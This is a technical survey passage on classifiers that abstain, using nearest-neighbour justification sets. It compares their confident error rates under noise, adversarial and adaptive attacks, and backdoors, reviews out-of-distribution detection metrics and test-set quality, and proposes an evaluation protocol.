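The baseline is a softmax threshold. Since any method can reduce its errors by answering less often, Virani and colleagues first found the radius with the highest coverage, then set the softmax cutoff and the number of neighbours $k$ to give similar coverage. The match is rough, with coverage on clean traffic signs of 49% for the fixed radius, 47% for the softmax threshold and 60% for the $k$ nearest examples. Matching also made the softmax threshold very strict. It withheld answers on 38% of clean digit images, although the digit classifier gets only 4% of them wrong.

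### Confident errors under strong disturbance

The next table gives the confident error rate, calculated from the published coverage and confident accuracy, under each dataset's strongest disturbance. H-2 is the more cautious hybrid of the two kinds of neighbourhood.

| Data | Disturbance | Softmax threshold | $k$ nearest | Fixed radius | H-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Stability | large noise | 53% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
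| Iris | large noise | 38% | 44% | 9% | 9% |
| Italy Power Demand | large noise | 23% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic Control | attack | 11% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| MNIST | attack | 83% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | attack | 59% | 37% | 14% | 10% |

In the rows for large noise, an "error" is a confident answer that differs from the label the input had before the noise. Noise this large may leave an input that belongs to no class or now resembles a different one, so the more useful result is how often each method answered confidently. The fixed radius gave almost no confident answers on two of the datasets, whereas the softmax threshold gave them for 80% of the power-demand inputs and 93% of the power-grid inputs.

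The attack on the digits made the network more confident than it was on clean ones. The softmax threshold accepted 62% of the clean images and 85% of the attacked ones, and 97% of the confident answers on attacked images were wrong. An attack that keeps raising the score of a wrong label produces the high score that the threshold accepts.

On the time series, checking the $k$ nearest examples helped identify which predictions were still right under attack, rather than just withholding an answer for every input that looked odd. The attack lowered the base classifier's accuracy to 57%. Predictions that passed the softmax threshold were right 56% of the time and those that failed it 58% of the time, so the threshold didn't help separate right predictions from wrong ones. With the $k$ nearest examples, 44% of the attacked series got a confident answer, and 95% of those answers were right.

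The two neighbour rules differ most on the digits. For 22% of the attacked digits, the $k$ nearest examples all had the predicted label. The fixed radius rule rejected every attacked digit, including these, so in at least one layer too few of those neighbours must have been within the radius. The attack probably pushed the embeddings well beyond those of any real digit. If so, the result depends partly on how far this attack moves the embeddings, and an altered digit that stayed closer to the real ones could get a different answer.

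### Clean inputs and mild noise

On clean inputs and mild noise, the softmax threshold did about as well as the fixed radius. Each cell of this table gives the softmax threshold's result first and the fixed radius's second.

| Data | Coverage, clean | Confident error rate, clean | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Stability | 66% / 62% | 0.3% / 0.5% | 9.9% / 7.6% | 21.5% / 8.7% |
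| Iris | 89% / 89% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2.2% / 0% |
| Italy Power Demand | 90% / 89% | 1.3% / 2.1% | 1.5% / 2.5% | 3.6% / 3.4% |
| Synthetic Control | 91% / 90% | 0.4% / 0% | 0.4% / 1.0% | 1.7% / 0.6% |
| MNIST | 62% / 59% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.7% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| Traffic signs | 47% / 49% | 0% / 0.0% | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.2% |

With Gaussian noise, the softmax threshold made fewer confident errors than the fixed radius on four of the six datasets. On the time series, it made fewer of these errors and also answered far more often, with a coverage of 73% against 49%. With uniform noise, the fixed radius began to do better, mainly on the power grid and the digits, but partly because it answered less often. On the digits, its coverage was only 11%, against 31% for the softmax threshold.

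The protection also withholds many correct labels on clean images. The fixed radius withheld labels for 41% of the clean digits, and the base classifier had labelled 91% of those correctly, so about ten correct labels were withheld for every error avoided. For the traffic signs the figure is nearly twenty. These ratios would be hard to accept for a classifier that only ever receives ordinary inputs, where a softmax threshold could be set much less strictly. The reason to use the fixed radius is to protect against inputs that are badly damaged or that someone has tampered with.

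### Rebuilding the image as a second check

When an attack moves an embedding deep into the wrong class, its neighbours all belong to that class, so checking more neighbours doesn't help. Bhushan and colleagues added a check that doesn't use neighbours.

Their network is a modified variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each number, and during training the program draws the number from a bell curve with those values. The decoder therefore has to produce a good image from any list close to the means. This encourages nearby lists to represent similar images, which a search for neighbours requires.

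The network learns to classify at the same time. In its usual form, the penalty that such joint training tries to minimise is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{j} \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2 \right) \;-\; \gamma \ln p_y .$$

The first term is the difference between the image $x$ and the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$. The second keeps the lists from drifting far apart, and the third is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The third term alone would let the encoder discard everything except the class, as the late layers of an ordinary classifier tend to do. The first term prevents this because the decoder needs the other details to rebuild the image.

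Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the network classifies it as a priority sign. The encoder places it among the priority signs, and all of its nearest training examples have the predicted label. But the decoder has learned to reconstruct priority signs from that part of the space, so the rebuilt image will look like a priority sign rather than the octagon in the photograph. If the two images differ by more than a set cutoff, the program adds an element to the justification set, and the answer becomes "ambiguous".

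With the neighbours alone, the program gave confident answers for 88.5% of the attacked traffic signs, and every one of those answers was wrong. With both checks, it gave confident answers for 6.7% of the attacked signs, but for only 57% of the clean ones.

The 88.5% figure is also much worse than Virani and colleagues' result for the $k$ nearest examples on attacked signs, where 41% got a confident answer. The networks differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly. One plausible reason for the gap is that Bhushan and colleagues look for neighbours in a single embedding, so when an attack succeeds there, no other layer provides contrary evidence.

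"Ambiguous" is an odd answer when the two images don't match. The altered stop sign's justification set would contain "priority" and the extra element, which stands for no class. Someone who reads "ambiguous" will expect the right label to be among the candidates, but "stop" isn't in the set. "Don't know" would be more accurate, and a builder could get that answer by emptying the set whenever the reconstruction fails.

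### Attacks that take the defence into account

The attacks in Virani and colleagues' experiments targeted the base classifier, so they succeed when the predicted label is wrong. For a confident error, the neighbours in every chosen layer must also have the wrong label and, with a fixed radius, lie close enough to count. An attack that ignores these conditions will meet them only by accident. The experiments measure how often this happens, but not how often someone who knows about the check could get past it.

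The difference has been large for other defences. Laidlaw and Feizi cite Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who showed that many published detectors of adversarial examples fail against attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Keeping a defence secret offers weak protection, because attackers may learn about it or work it out from its answers.

Papernot and McDaniel tested their Deep k-Nearest Neighbors method, which counts disagreeing neighbours in every layer and turns the count into a credibility score, against attacks adapted to it, and reported that it withstood them. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the method for MNIST digits and repeated one of those attacks, limiting the change to each pixel to 0.2. The method classified 89% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 99% of clean ones. Under a stronger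 attack that they designed, it got 17% right at the same limit and none right at a limit of 0.3. They assumed that the attacker knows the network and all the stored training examples, as serious tests usually do.

Most of the altered digits had low credibility, which would make a wrong label less harmful. Sitawarin and Wagner tried rejecting every digit with a credibility below 0.1. This lowered the share of clean digits that the method accepted and labelled correctly from 98.8% to 91.2%, but 28% of the adversarial examples still passed at the smaller limit and 43% at the larger one. Their attack didn't try to raise the credibility, so the defence is probably weaker than these figures suggest. They still consider credibility a more robust signal than a softmax probability.

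One example in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors suggests that a justification set might resist such attacks better. An altered 6 that the method classified as a 5 had almost only 5s as neighbours in the last layer, but mostly 6s in the first. The method adds up the votes from all layers, so the later layers can outvote the first. A justification set would keep both labels, so an attacker would need unanimity instead of a majority.

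This advantage requires a layer early enough to keep the original neighbours, but Virani and colleagues used two late ones. It is also untested, because Sitawarin and Wagner didn't attack a scheme that requires unanimity. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt the zero for attacked digits but doesn't refute it.

Late layers seem to be the weak point. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) reports that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors has poor robustness on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and that the conflict between robustness and accuracy gets much worse in deeper layers. Its remedy starts with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) likewise finds that neighbour search can be more robust with embeddings from adversarial training, or from training without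 labels, than with those from an ordinary classifier. A builder who expects attacks should therefore consider changing the network as well as checking its neighbours, although this gives up the convenience of a pre-trained classifier.

An attacker can also interfere during training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes the network behave normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Yang, Virani and Iyer (2020) report in *Countermeasure against backdoor attacks using epistemic classifiers* that the justification scheme detects such attacks on several public datasets. This seems plausible when the trigger takes effect only in the later layers, because an early layer would still place the image among examples of its true class. But if the attacker planted the trigger through mislabelled training images, those images may also be among the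 stored examples. An input with the trigger could then have neighbours that support the wrong label, so detection also depends on where the stored examples come from.

### Why the option to abstain can defeat an attacker

Measured results apply only to the attacks tested. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, but it relies on assumptions about what the attacker can do.

In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a small change to an input can move its embedding very far. Their attacker can move an embedding any distance, but only in a few randomly chosen directions. They prove that this attacker defeats any classifier that must label every input, however well separated the classes are.

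To see why, imagine a sphere so large that all the data look like a single point at its centre. The classifier assigns a label to every spot on the sphere, so at least one label must cover half of the surface or less. If an input with that label is moved far enough in a random direction to reach the sphere, it gets a different label about half the time or more. Better training can change where the labels lie on the sphere, but it can't prevent this.

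Now suppose the classifier abstains unless the embedding lies within a distance $\tau$ of a training example. It then answers "don't know" on almost all of the sphere. To cause an error, the attacker must bring the embedding within $\tau$ of an example with a wrong label. Suppose one such example lies at a distance $r$, and the attacker can move the embedding only along a single random line. The line comes close enough only if its angle to the direction of that example is at most $\arcsin(\tau/r)$. If $\tau$ is a tenth of $r$, the chance of this is 6.4% in two dimensions, 0.5% in three and about 3 in 10 billion in ten. Even with 10,000 such examples at that distance, the attacker's chance in ten dimensions is at most about 3 in a million.

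The attacker's chance of success is roughly proportional to $(\tau/r)^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, doubling $\tau$ lets the classifier answer more ordinary inputs but multiplies the attacker's chance by about 500. Reducing $\tau$ lowers that chance but eventually leaves ordinary inputs with no example within reach. Balcan and colleagues give a method with theoretical guarantees for choosing $\tau$ from data. In experiments with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar inputs similar embeddings, they got high accuracy under attack with few abstentions.

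This result supports using a fixed radius rather than the $k$ nearest examples, because every point has $k$ nearest examples, so even points far from the data would get a label. It doesn't guarantee anything for a real network, where an attacker looks for the most harmful direction rather than a random one, and the directions a classifier responds to most strongly often lead to another class.

### The price of a larger abstention region

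A builder can always make a classifier more cautious, and Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove what this costs. They use two measures. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on, and the adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining. So the nominal error penalises abstention and the adversarial error doesn't. The published results for the digits and the traffic signs convert easily into these terms:

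| Method | Digits, nominal | Digits, adversarial | Signs, nominal | Signs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 4% | 98% | 3% | 92% |
| Softmax threshold | 38% | 83% | 53% | 59% |
| $k$ nearest | 33% | 22% | 40% | 37% |
| Fixed radius | 41% | 0% | 51% | 14% |
| H-2 | 51% | 0% | 62% | 10% |

Al Makdah and colleagues proved a theorem about a classifier with two classes and fixed boundaries between them. Enlarging the region where the classifier abstains raises its nominal error and lowers its adversarial error. Every clean input in the added region that used to get a correct label now counts as a nominal error, and every attacked input there that used to get a wrong label no longer counts as an adversarial error. No input has the opposite effect on either error. The result holds wherever the added region lies and however it was chosen, provided that both kinds of input occur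 there.

The paper illustrates the theorem with two classes whose inputs are single numbers. The inputs follow exponential distributions with rates of 1.5 and 0.5, which the attack changes to 1.2 and 0.7. Without abstention, a classifier that switches from the first class to the second at 1.1 has a nominal error of 31% and an adversarial error of 40%. If it abstains between 0.8 and 1.4, the nominal error rises to 40% and the adversarial error falls to 31%. In tests with four digit classifiers, raising the cutoff for abstention also increased the nominal error and reduced the adversarial error of each one.

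The last two rows of the table illustrate the theorem. H-2 abstains everywhere the fixed radius does and in some other places, so on the traffic signs it has higher nominal error and lower adversarial error. The theorem doesn't apply when neither method's abstention region contains the other's, and then one method can be better on both measures. The $k$ nearest examples beat the softmax threshold on both measures in both datasets, and the fixed radius does so on the traffic signs. Al Makdah and colleagues also derive a condition for the best region in one dimension. Extending the region slightly must remove the same amount of adversarial error per unit of nominal error added, whichever edge is extended. If one edge gave a better trade-off than another, the builder could improve the region by extending it there and shrinking it elsewhere.

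Laidlaw and Feizi quantify the trade-off between nominal and adversarial error for a simple rule that abstains on any input within a distance $\gamma$ of the classifier's boundary. Let $F(d)$ be the share of clean inputs that the classifier either gets wrong or gets right but within a distance $d$ of the boundary. The nominal error is $F(\gamma)$. If an attacker can move an input by up to $\epsilon$, the adversarial error is at most $F(\epsilon - \gamma)$, because a successful attack has to cross the boundary and go a further $\gamma$ beyond it. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.3, $F(0.1)$ is 5% and $F(0.2)$ is 15%. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.1 gives a nominal error of 5% and an adversarial error of at most 15%. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.2 increases the nominal error to 15% and lowers the limit on adversarial error to 5%.

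Measuring the distance to the boundary is slow for a deep network, so Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks with "abstain" as an additional class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks made fewer errors of both kinds than the margin rule. They also usually abstained on pure noise, which a rule based only on the boundary may not do.

Their definition of adversarial error is stricter than the one behind the table. They count an input as an error if any permitted change to it would make the network give a wrong label instead of abstaining, and they tested each network with six attacks designed to get past both the classifier and the abstention. The figures in the table come from a single attack that ignored the abstention. Under the stricter definition, the 14% for the fixed radius on traffic signs and the 0% on digits are only lower limits.

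## Measuring errors on inputs from outside the training distribution

The main experiments by Virani and colleagues used noise and attacks, not classes that the classifier had never seen. This difference affects what counts as an error. A noisy 7 is still a 7, so a confident "7" is right. But none of a digit classifier's labels is right for a letter, so any confident answer is wrong. On such inputs, confident accuracy is always zero and the confident error rate equals coverage, so we can only measure how often the classifier answers confidently.

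### How a few unfamiliar inputs change the error rate

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, and 5% of them belong to no class on its list. It answers confidently on 80% of the familiar inputs, and 1% of those answers are wrong. It also answers confidently on 20% of the unfamiliar inputs.

| | Inputs | Confident answers | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 7,600 | 76 |
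| Unfamiliar | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,700 | 176 |

Across all inputs, 2.3% of confident answers are wrong, more than twice the rate on familiar inputs. More than half of the errors come from 5% of the inputs.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, $c$ the coverage on familiar inputs, $e$ the share of confident answers on familiar inputs that are wrong, and $u$ the coverage on unfamiliar inputs. The share of all confident answers that are wrong is then

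$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,c\,e + \pi u}{(1-\pi)\,c + \pi u}.$$

The next table varies $\pi$ and leaves the classifier unchanged.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Confident answers | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 7,940 | 99 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 7,700 | 176 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 6,800 | 464 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,040 | 20.8% |

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs cause the same number of errors when $\pi$ is about 3.8%. Above that share, halving $u$ removes more errors than halving $e$. At 5%, for example, halving $u$ removes 50 errors and halving $e$ removes 38.

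A developer rarely knows $\pi$ in advance, and it can change from one week to the next. A single error rate for a test set that mixes both kinds of input applies only to that mixture. If the developer reports $c$, $e$ and $u$ separately, users can combine them with their own estimate of $\pi$.

### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Most research on unfamiliar inputs concerns detectors that give each input a single score and reject it if the score is too low. Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. The first, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If every accepted input got a confident answer, FPR@95 would equal $u$ for a classifier with $c$ at 95%. The second, AUROC, summarizes performance over all possible cutoffs.

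AUROC and FPR@95 can rank detectors differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports an ImageNet comparison in which a detector based on the network's final scores had an AUROC of 86% and an FPR@95 of 58%. A distance-based detector was worse on AUROC, at 84%, but better on FPR@95, at 55%.

Neither figure penalises a wrong label on a familiar input. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a malamute, accepting the photograph still counts as correct. Both figures also count "ambiguous" and "don't know" as the same rejection, although an "ambiguous" answer for an unfamiliar input can mislead. If the answer for a photograph of a fox is {husky, malamute}, the reader will try to choose between two wrong labels.

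A justification set with fixed settings doesn't produce a score, so it has no AUROC, and its coverage on familiar inputs is usually far below 95%. On clean MNIST digits, for instance, the fixed radius gave 59% coverage. Comparing its errors on unfamiliar inputs with another detector's FPR@95 would therefore be unfair. A fair comparison would make the other detector stricter until it also accepts only 59% of the familiar digits.

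A stricter cutoff may still let some unfamiliar inputs through. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows this with a network trained on MNIST digits and tested on images of clothing. The network gives very low uncertainty to some of the clothing and high uncertainty to some digits.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun and colleagues introduced a distance-based detector that is closely related to the justification set. It takes an input's embedding from the second-to-last layer, divides it by its length and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. If that distance exceeds a cutoff, the detector rejects the input. Choosing the cutoff requires only familiar data, and the detector does not use the examples' labels.

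The $k$-th nearest example lies within a given radius exactly when at least $k$ examples do. So a search within a fixed radius already includes this test with $k = 1$, because the support is empty when no example is close enough. Sun and colleagues used much larger values of $k$, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A thousand neighbours would hardly ever all have the same label, but a builder could use a smaller number for the label check, for example by requiring 50 examples within the radius and comparing the labels of only the nearest ten.

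This table shows the FPR@95, averaged over five unfamiliar test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The last column shows results with contrastive training, which here pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label.

| Training data | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | $k$-th nearest example | $k$-th nearest, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 38% | 29% | 11% |
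| ImageNet | 67% | 87% | 55% | 38% |

The averages combine very different results for individual test sets. With ordinary training on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 11% of the texture images but 78% of the photographs of places. With contrastive training on CIFAR-10, it accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training images much more than most of the other test sets do.

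Dividing each embedding by its length was essential. Without this step, the FPR@95 on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points, so the detector accepted almost everything. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long embeddings can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Virani and colleagues describe their radius using plain Euclidean distance, so anyone building their scheme should test it with and without this step.

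The detector needs few stored examples. Using a random 1% of the ImageNet training data and reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10 raised the FPR@95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%. A justification set would probably lose more from such a cut, because it also needs the examples with conflicting labels, which may be rare.

Sun and colleagues justify the method with the same kind of mixture as in the calculation above. They assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, with density $c_0$, outside the regions where familiar ones are common. Suppose we want to accept an input only if it is familiar with probability at least $\beta$. Its density among familiar inputs must then satisfy

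$$p_{\text{in}}(z) \;\ge\; \frac{\beta\,\pi\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\pi)}.$$

The distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th nearest of $n$ examples gives an estimate of this density, $k / (n\,b\,r_k^{\,m-1})$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding and $b$ is a constant. The exponent is $m-1$ because the embeddings all have the same norm and so lie on the surface of a sphere. The estimate decreases as $r_k$ increases, so a cutoff on distance is equivalent to a cutoff on estimated density.

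According to this formula, the best cutoff is proportional to $((1-\pi)/\pi)^{1/(m-1)}$. For an embedding with 512 numbers, raising $\pi$ from 5% to 50% shrinks the cutoff by only about 0.6%. Real embeddings vary in far fewer than 512 directions, so the true effect is probably larger. The assumption of an even spread is also wrong for near out-of-distribution inputs, which gather around the familiar classes.

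Nearest-neighbour detection has since become a standard baseline. Rajasekaran and colleagues report that it did best among the methods for already trained networks in OpenOOD, a widely used collection of near and far test sets. Their own detector, which adds a second distance, raised AUROC on ImageNet only from 80.8% to 81.4% for near images and from 98.0% to 98.4% for far ones. The gain was larger on scanned documents, where their detector made 39 errors on 500 test images, compared with 79 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

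### Risk-coverage curves and their areas

A risk-coverage curve includes wrong labels on familiar inputs, which measures of detection leave out. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the selective risk as the average error on accepted inputs. If each label is scored only as right or wrong, this is one minus confident accuracy. To draw the curve, a developer moves the cutoff from strict to lenient and plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

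*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found that a few very confident mistakes can dominate this area. Suppose a classifier ranks 1,000 inputs from most to least confident and gets the first one wrong but the next two right. The selective risk is 100% after one input, 50% after two and 33% after three. The first mistake adds about eleven times as much to the area as a mistake in the middle of the ranking.

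Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with what they call generalised risk, which is the confident error rate. Its average over all levels of coverage is the AUGRC. The mistake at the top of the ranking now counts only twice as much as the one in the middle, because it is accepted at twice as many levels of coverage.

For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the new measure has a simple formula. Let $q$ be the probability that a correct prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Then

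$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

If $a$ and $q$ are both 0.9, the AUGRC is $0.009 + 0.005$, or 1.4%. With random confidence scores, $q$ is 0.5 and the AUGRC is 5%. A perfect ranking still gives an AUGRC of 0.5%, because the average includes lenient cutoffs that accept wrong predictions.

The choice of measure affects which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC rated one method above another that had both higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking. Four very confident mistakes, out of 446, accounted for much of the better method's worse score. The images behind such mistakes were often ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC partly measured the quality of the test labels.

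Both areas average over cutoffs that may never be used. They also require a more lenient cutoff to keep every input already accepted and add new ones. With a justification set, a growing radius also takes confident answers away from some inputs, so two radii with the same coverage can have very different confident error rates. For a three-answer scheme, the results at the chosen radius are more informative than an area.

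### Two scores with two thresholds

A classifier with a single score has to use it to reject both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones whose label is probably wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate score and threshold for each task. The program accepts a label only if the input seems familiar by one score and the label seems right by the other.

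They evaluate such a pair by counting the familiar inputs that the program accepts with the right label. Precision is that count divided by the number of all accepted inputs, and recall is it divided by the number of all familiar inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the first mixture above, 7,524 confident answers are right, so precision is 7,524/7,700, or 97.7%, recall is 7,524/9,500, or 79.2%, and F1 is 87.5%.

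Li and colleagues then try many pairs of thresholds on the test data and report the highest F1, which they call DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring"). A second measure, DS-AURC, takes the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage and averages these values. Both measures use the thresholds that turn out best on the test data, which a developer couldn't know beforehand. Adding a second score can't make either measure worse, because the thresholds tried include one so lenient that the second score has no effect. A small improvement is therefore weak evidence that the second score is useful.

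The main experiments used the highest softmax probability to judge the label and tried 18 other scores to judge whether the input was familiar. The table compares softmax alone with the best second score for each test and measure. DS-AURC is given as a percentage. The last two rows are for a larger network, DINOv3, with fewer second scores to choose from.

| Training data and test inputs | DS-F1, softmax alone | DS-F1, best pair | DS-AURC, softmax alone | DS-AURC, best pair |
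|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.4 | 67.7 | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.0 | 59.2 | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, near | 70.6 | 70.7 | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, far | 79.1 | 79.6 | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, larger network, near | 75.4 | 76.8 | 16.8% | 14.6% |
| ImageNet, larger network, far | 84.4 | 85.3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a second score helps with far inputs but adds little for near ones. The first four rows support this, but with the larger network, DS-F1 improved more on near inputs than on far ones. The small gain on near inputs may therefore be partly due to the embeddings of smaller networks.

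On CIFAR-100, better training helped more than adding a second score. The SURE+ training recipe mixes and distorts the training images and averages the network's weights over time, among other changes. With softmax as the only score, it raised DS-F1 from 67.4 to 70.7 on near inputs and from 57.0 to 61.4 on far ones, and accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

On its own, nearest-neighbour distance performed worse than softmax, but adding it to softmax improved the results. With distance alone, F1 on ImageNet was 67.9 for near inputs and 77.8 for far ones, both lower than with softmax alone. A misclassified photograph of a known class is often close to many training examples, so a distance check would not reject it. Adding distance to softmax as a second score reduced DS-AURC from 24.1% to 22.9% on near inputs and from 9.8% to 7.9% on far ones. A justification set also checks both that the input is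 close to training examples and that there is evidence for the label, but it takes that evidence from the neighbours instead of softmax.

### Thresholds on a new kind of input

Li and colleagues also tested thresholds chosen without using the test data. They set the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier on validation data whose unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, then applied them to a test whose unfamiliar images were MNIST digits. The second score, ReAct, caps unusually large values in the embedding.

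| Scores | F1 on validation data | F1 on test data, thresholds from validation | F1 on test data, best thresholds in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen on validation data, the pair was still the best of the three, but only by about one point. It scored 5.9 points below what the same two scores could have achieved on the test data. Either score alone would have beaten it with the right threshold. The main problem was that the softmax threshold was too strict, at 0.93 instead of the best value of 0.37.

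All these F1 values are low partly because of the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images in the tests. With an equal mixture, a classifier with 77% accuracy can reach an F1 of 51 by accepting everything. A best possible F1 of 31.9 means that the digits outnumbered the familiar images by almost three to one or more. A system that receives far fewer unfamiliar inputs would have a higher F1 and might need different thresholds. Scores from tests with different mixtures are not comparable, which may be why the far inputs for CIFAR-100 appear harder than the near ones.

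### Test images with the wrong status

A test of unfamiliar inputs also depends on whether the inputs are really unfamiliar. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for unfamiliar images inside ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images and assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 of them. One image that Rozumnyi and colleagues found shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but ImageNet had labelled it "electric ray".

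Two trained annotators independently examined each of the 2,597 images. For each image, they had a description written by a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and a list of similar-looking classes. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they assigned a status only if all three agreed.

| Earlier verdict | Images | Outside all classes | Contains a known class | Still ambiguous |
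|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Only a quarter of the images were clearly outside the thousand classes, and 37% contained at least one of those classes. Even among the images that the earlier project had explicitly marked as outside ImageNet, 42% contained a known class.

Such mistakes make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a fifth of the "unfamiliar" test images contain a known class, and a detector accepts 95% of these and 10% of the truly unfamiliar ones. It will appear to accept $0.2 \times 95\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 27\%$ of the unfamiliar images. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eleven older test sets with small samples that other researchers had cleaned by hand. The best detector's FPR@95 was lower on the cleaned sample every time, falling from 22.6% to 12.2%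 on average. For one set it fell from 30% to 7%, but that sample had only 151 images.

The 655 images that remained are much harder than those older sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained for ImageNet classification, and the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%. With EVA02-L, the most accurate of these networks, the best detector accepted 65% of the new images, compared with 17% on NINCO, another carefully checked set. With the same network, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 75% of the new images and softmax probability accepted 71%. The nearest-neighbour detector did worse than softmax probability with seven of the eight networks.

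Every image is in the set because someone once mistook it for a known class, and in more than half of them the object is a close relative of the original label, such as another breed or a similar species. These rates are therefore not typical of unfamiliar inputs in general, but the set is the relevant test for a classifier whose users may send it lookalikes.

Models that match images with text were better at rejecting unfamiliar images when they also had names for things outside the class list. For each ImageNet class, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 similar things that are not in ImageNet. If an image matched one of these names better than the class names, its score dropped. The best model then accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects, it accepted only 6%, so it could tell the objects apart once it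 had the right names. A builder could try something similar, which Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test, by storing examples of lookalikes in a justification set under the label "other". A new input with one of these examples as a neighbour could not then get a confident answer.

### A protocol for three answers

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. It uses the dog-breed classifier as an example.

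1. Choose several breeds to leave out before training begins. They provide the near inputs, and photographs of cats, cars and rooms provide the far ones. If the embedding comes from a large pretrained model, check whether that model trained on the omitted breeds.
2. Divide the familiar photographs into a training set, which also supplies the stored examples, a tuning set and a test set. A scheme with conformal p-values needs a further set for calibration, since its guarantee doesn't hold for examples that helped to tune the score.
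3. Divide the unfamiliar photographs by class. If some photographs of a breed are in the tuning set, keep all photographs of that breed out of the test set. Otherwise the test won't show how the settings work on a new kind of input.
4. Ask two people to check the unfamiliar test photographs separately. Remove any that show a known breed, and report how many they could not settle.
5. Fix the layers, the radius, the number of neighbours and any thresholds on the tuning data. Set a softmax threshold to the same coverage on familiar tuning photographs, as a baseline. Then run the test once.
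6. Report the number of each kind of answer separately for familiar, near and far inputs. Separate the don't-know answers with an empty justification set from those with contrary evidence.
7. Calculate the overall error rate for several shares of unfamiliar inputs. If the report also includes the best result in hindsight, label it as such.

The results might look like this:

| Test inputs | Number | Confident | Ambiguous | Don't know | Confident errors |
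|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2,000 | 1,600 | 260 | 140 | 16 |
| Near | 500 | 150 | 230 | 120 | 150 |
| Far | 500 | 50 | 60 | 390 | 50 |

If 5% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, half of them near and half far, 2.3% of the confident answers will be wrong, as in the first calculation. If the unfamiliar inputs are all near, the figure is 2.9%, and if they are all far, it is 1.6%.

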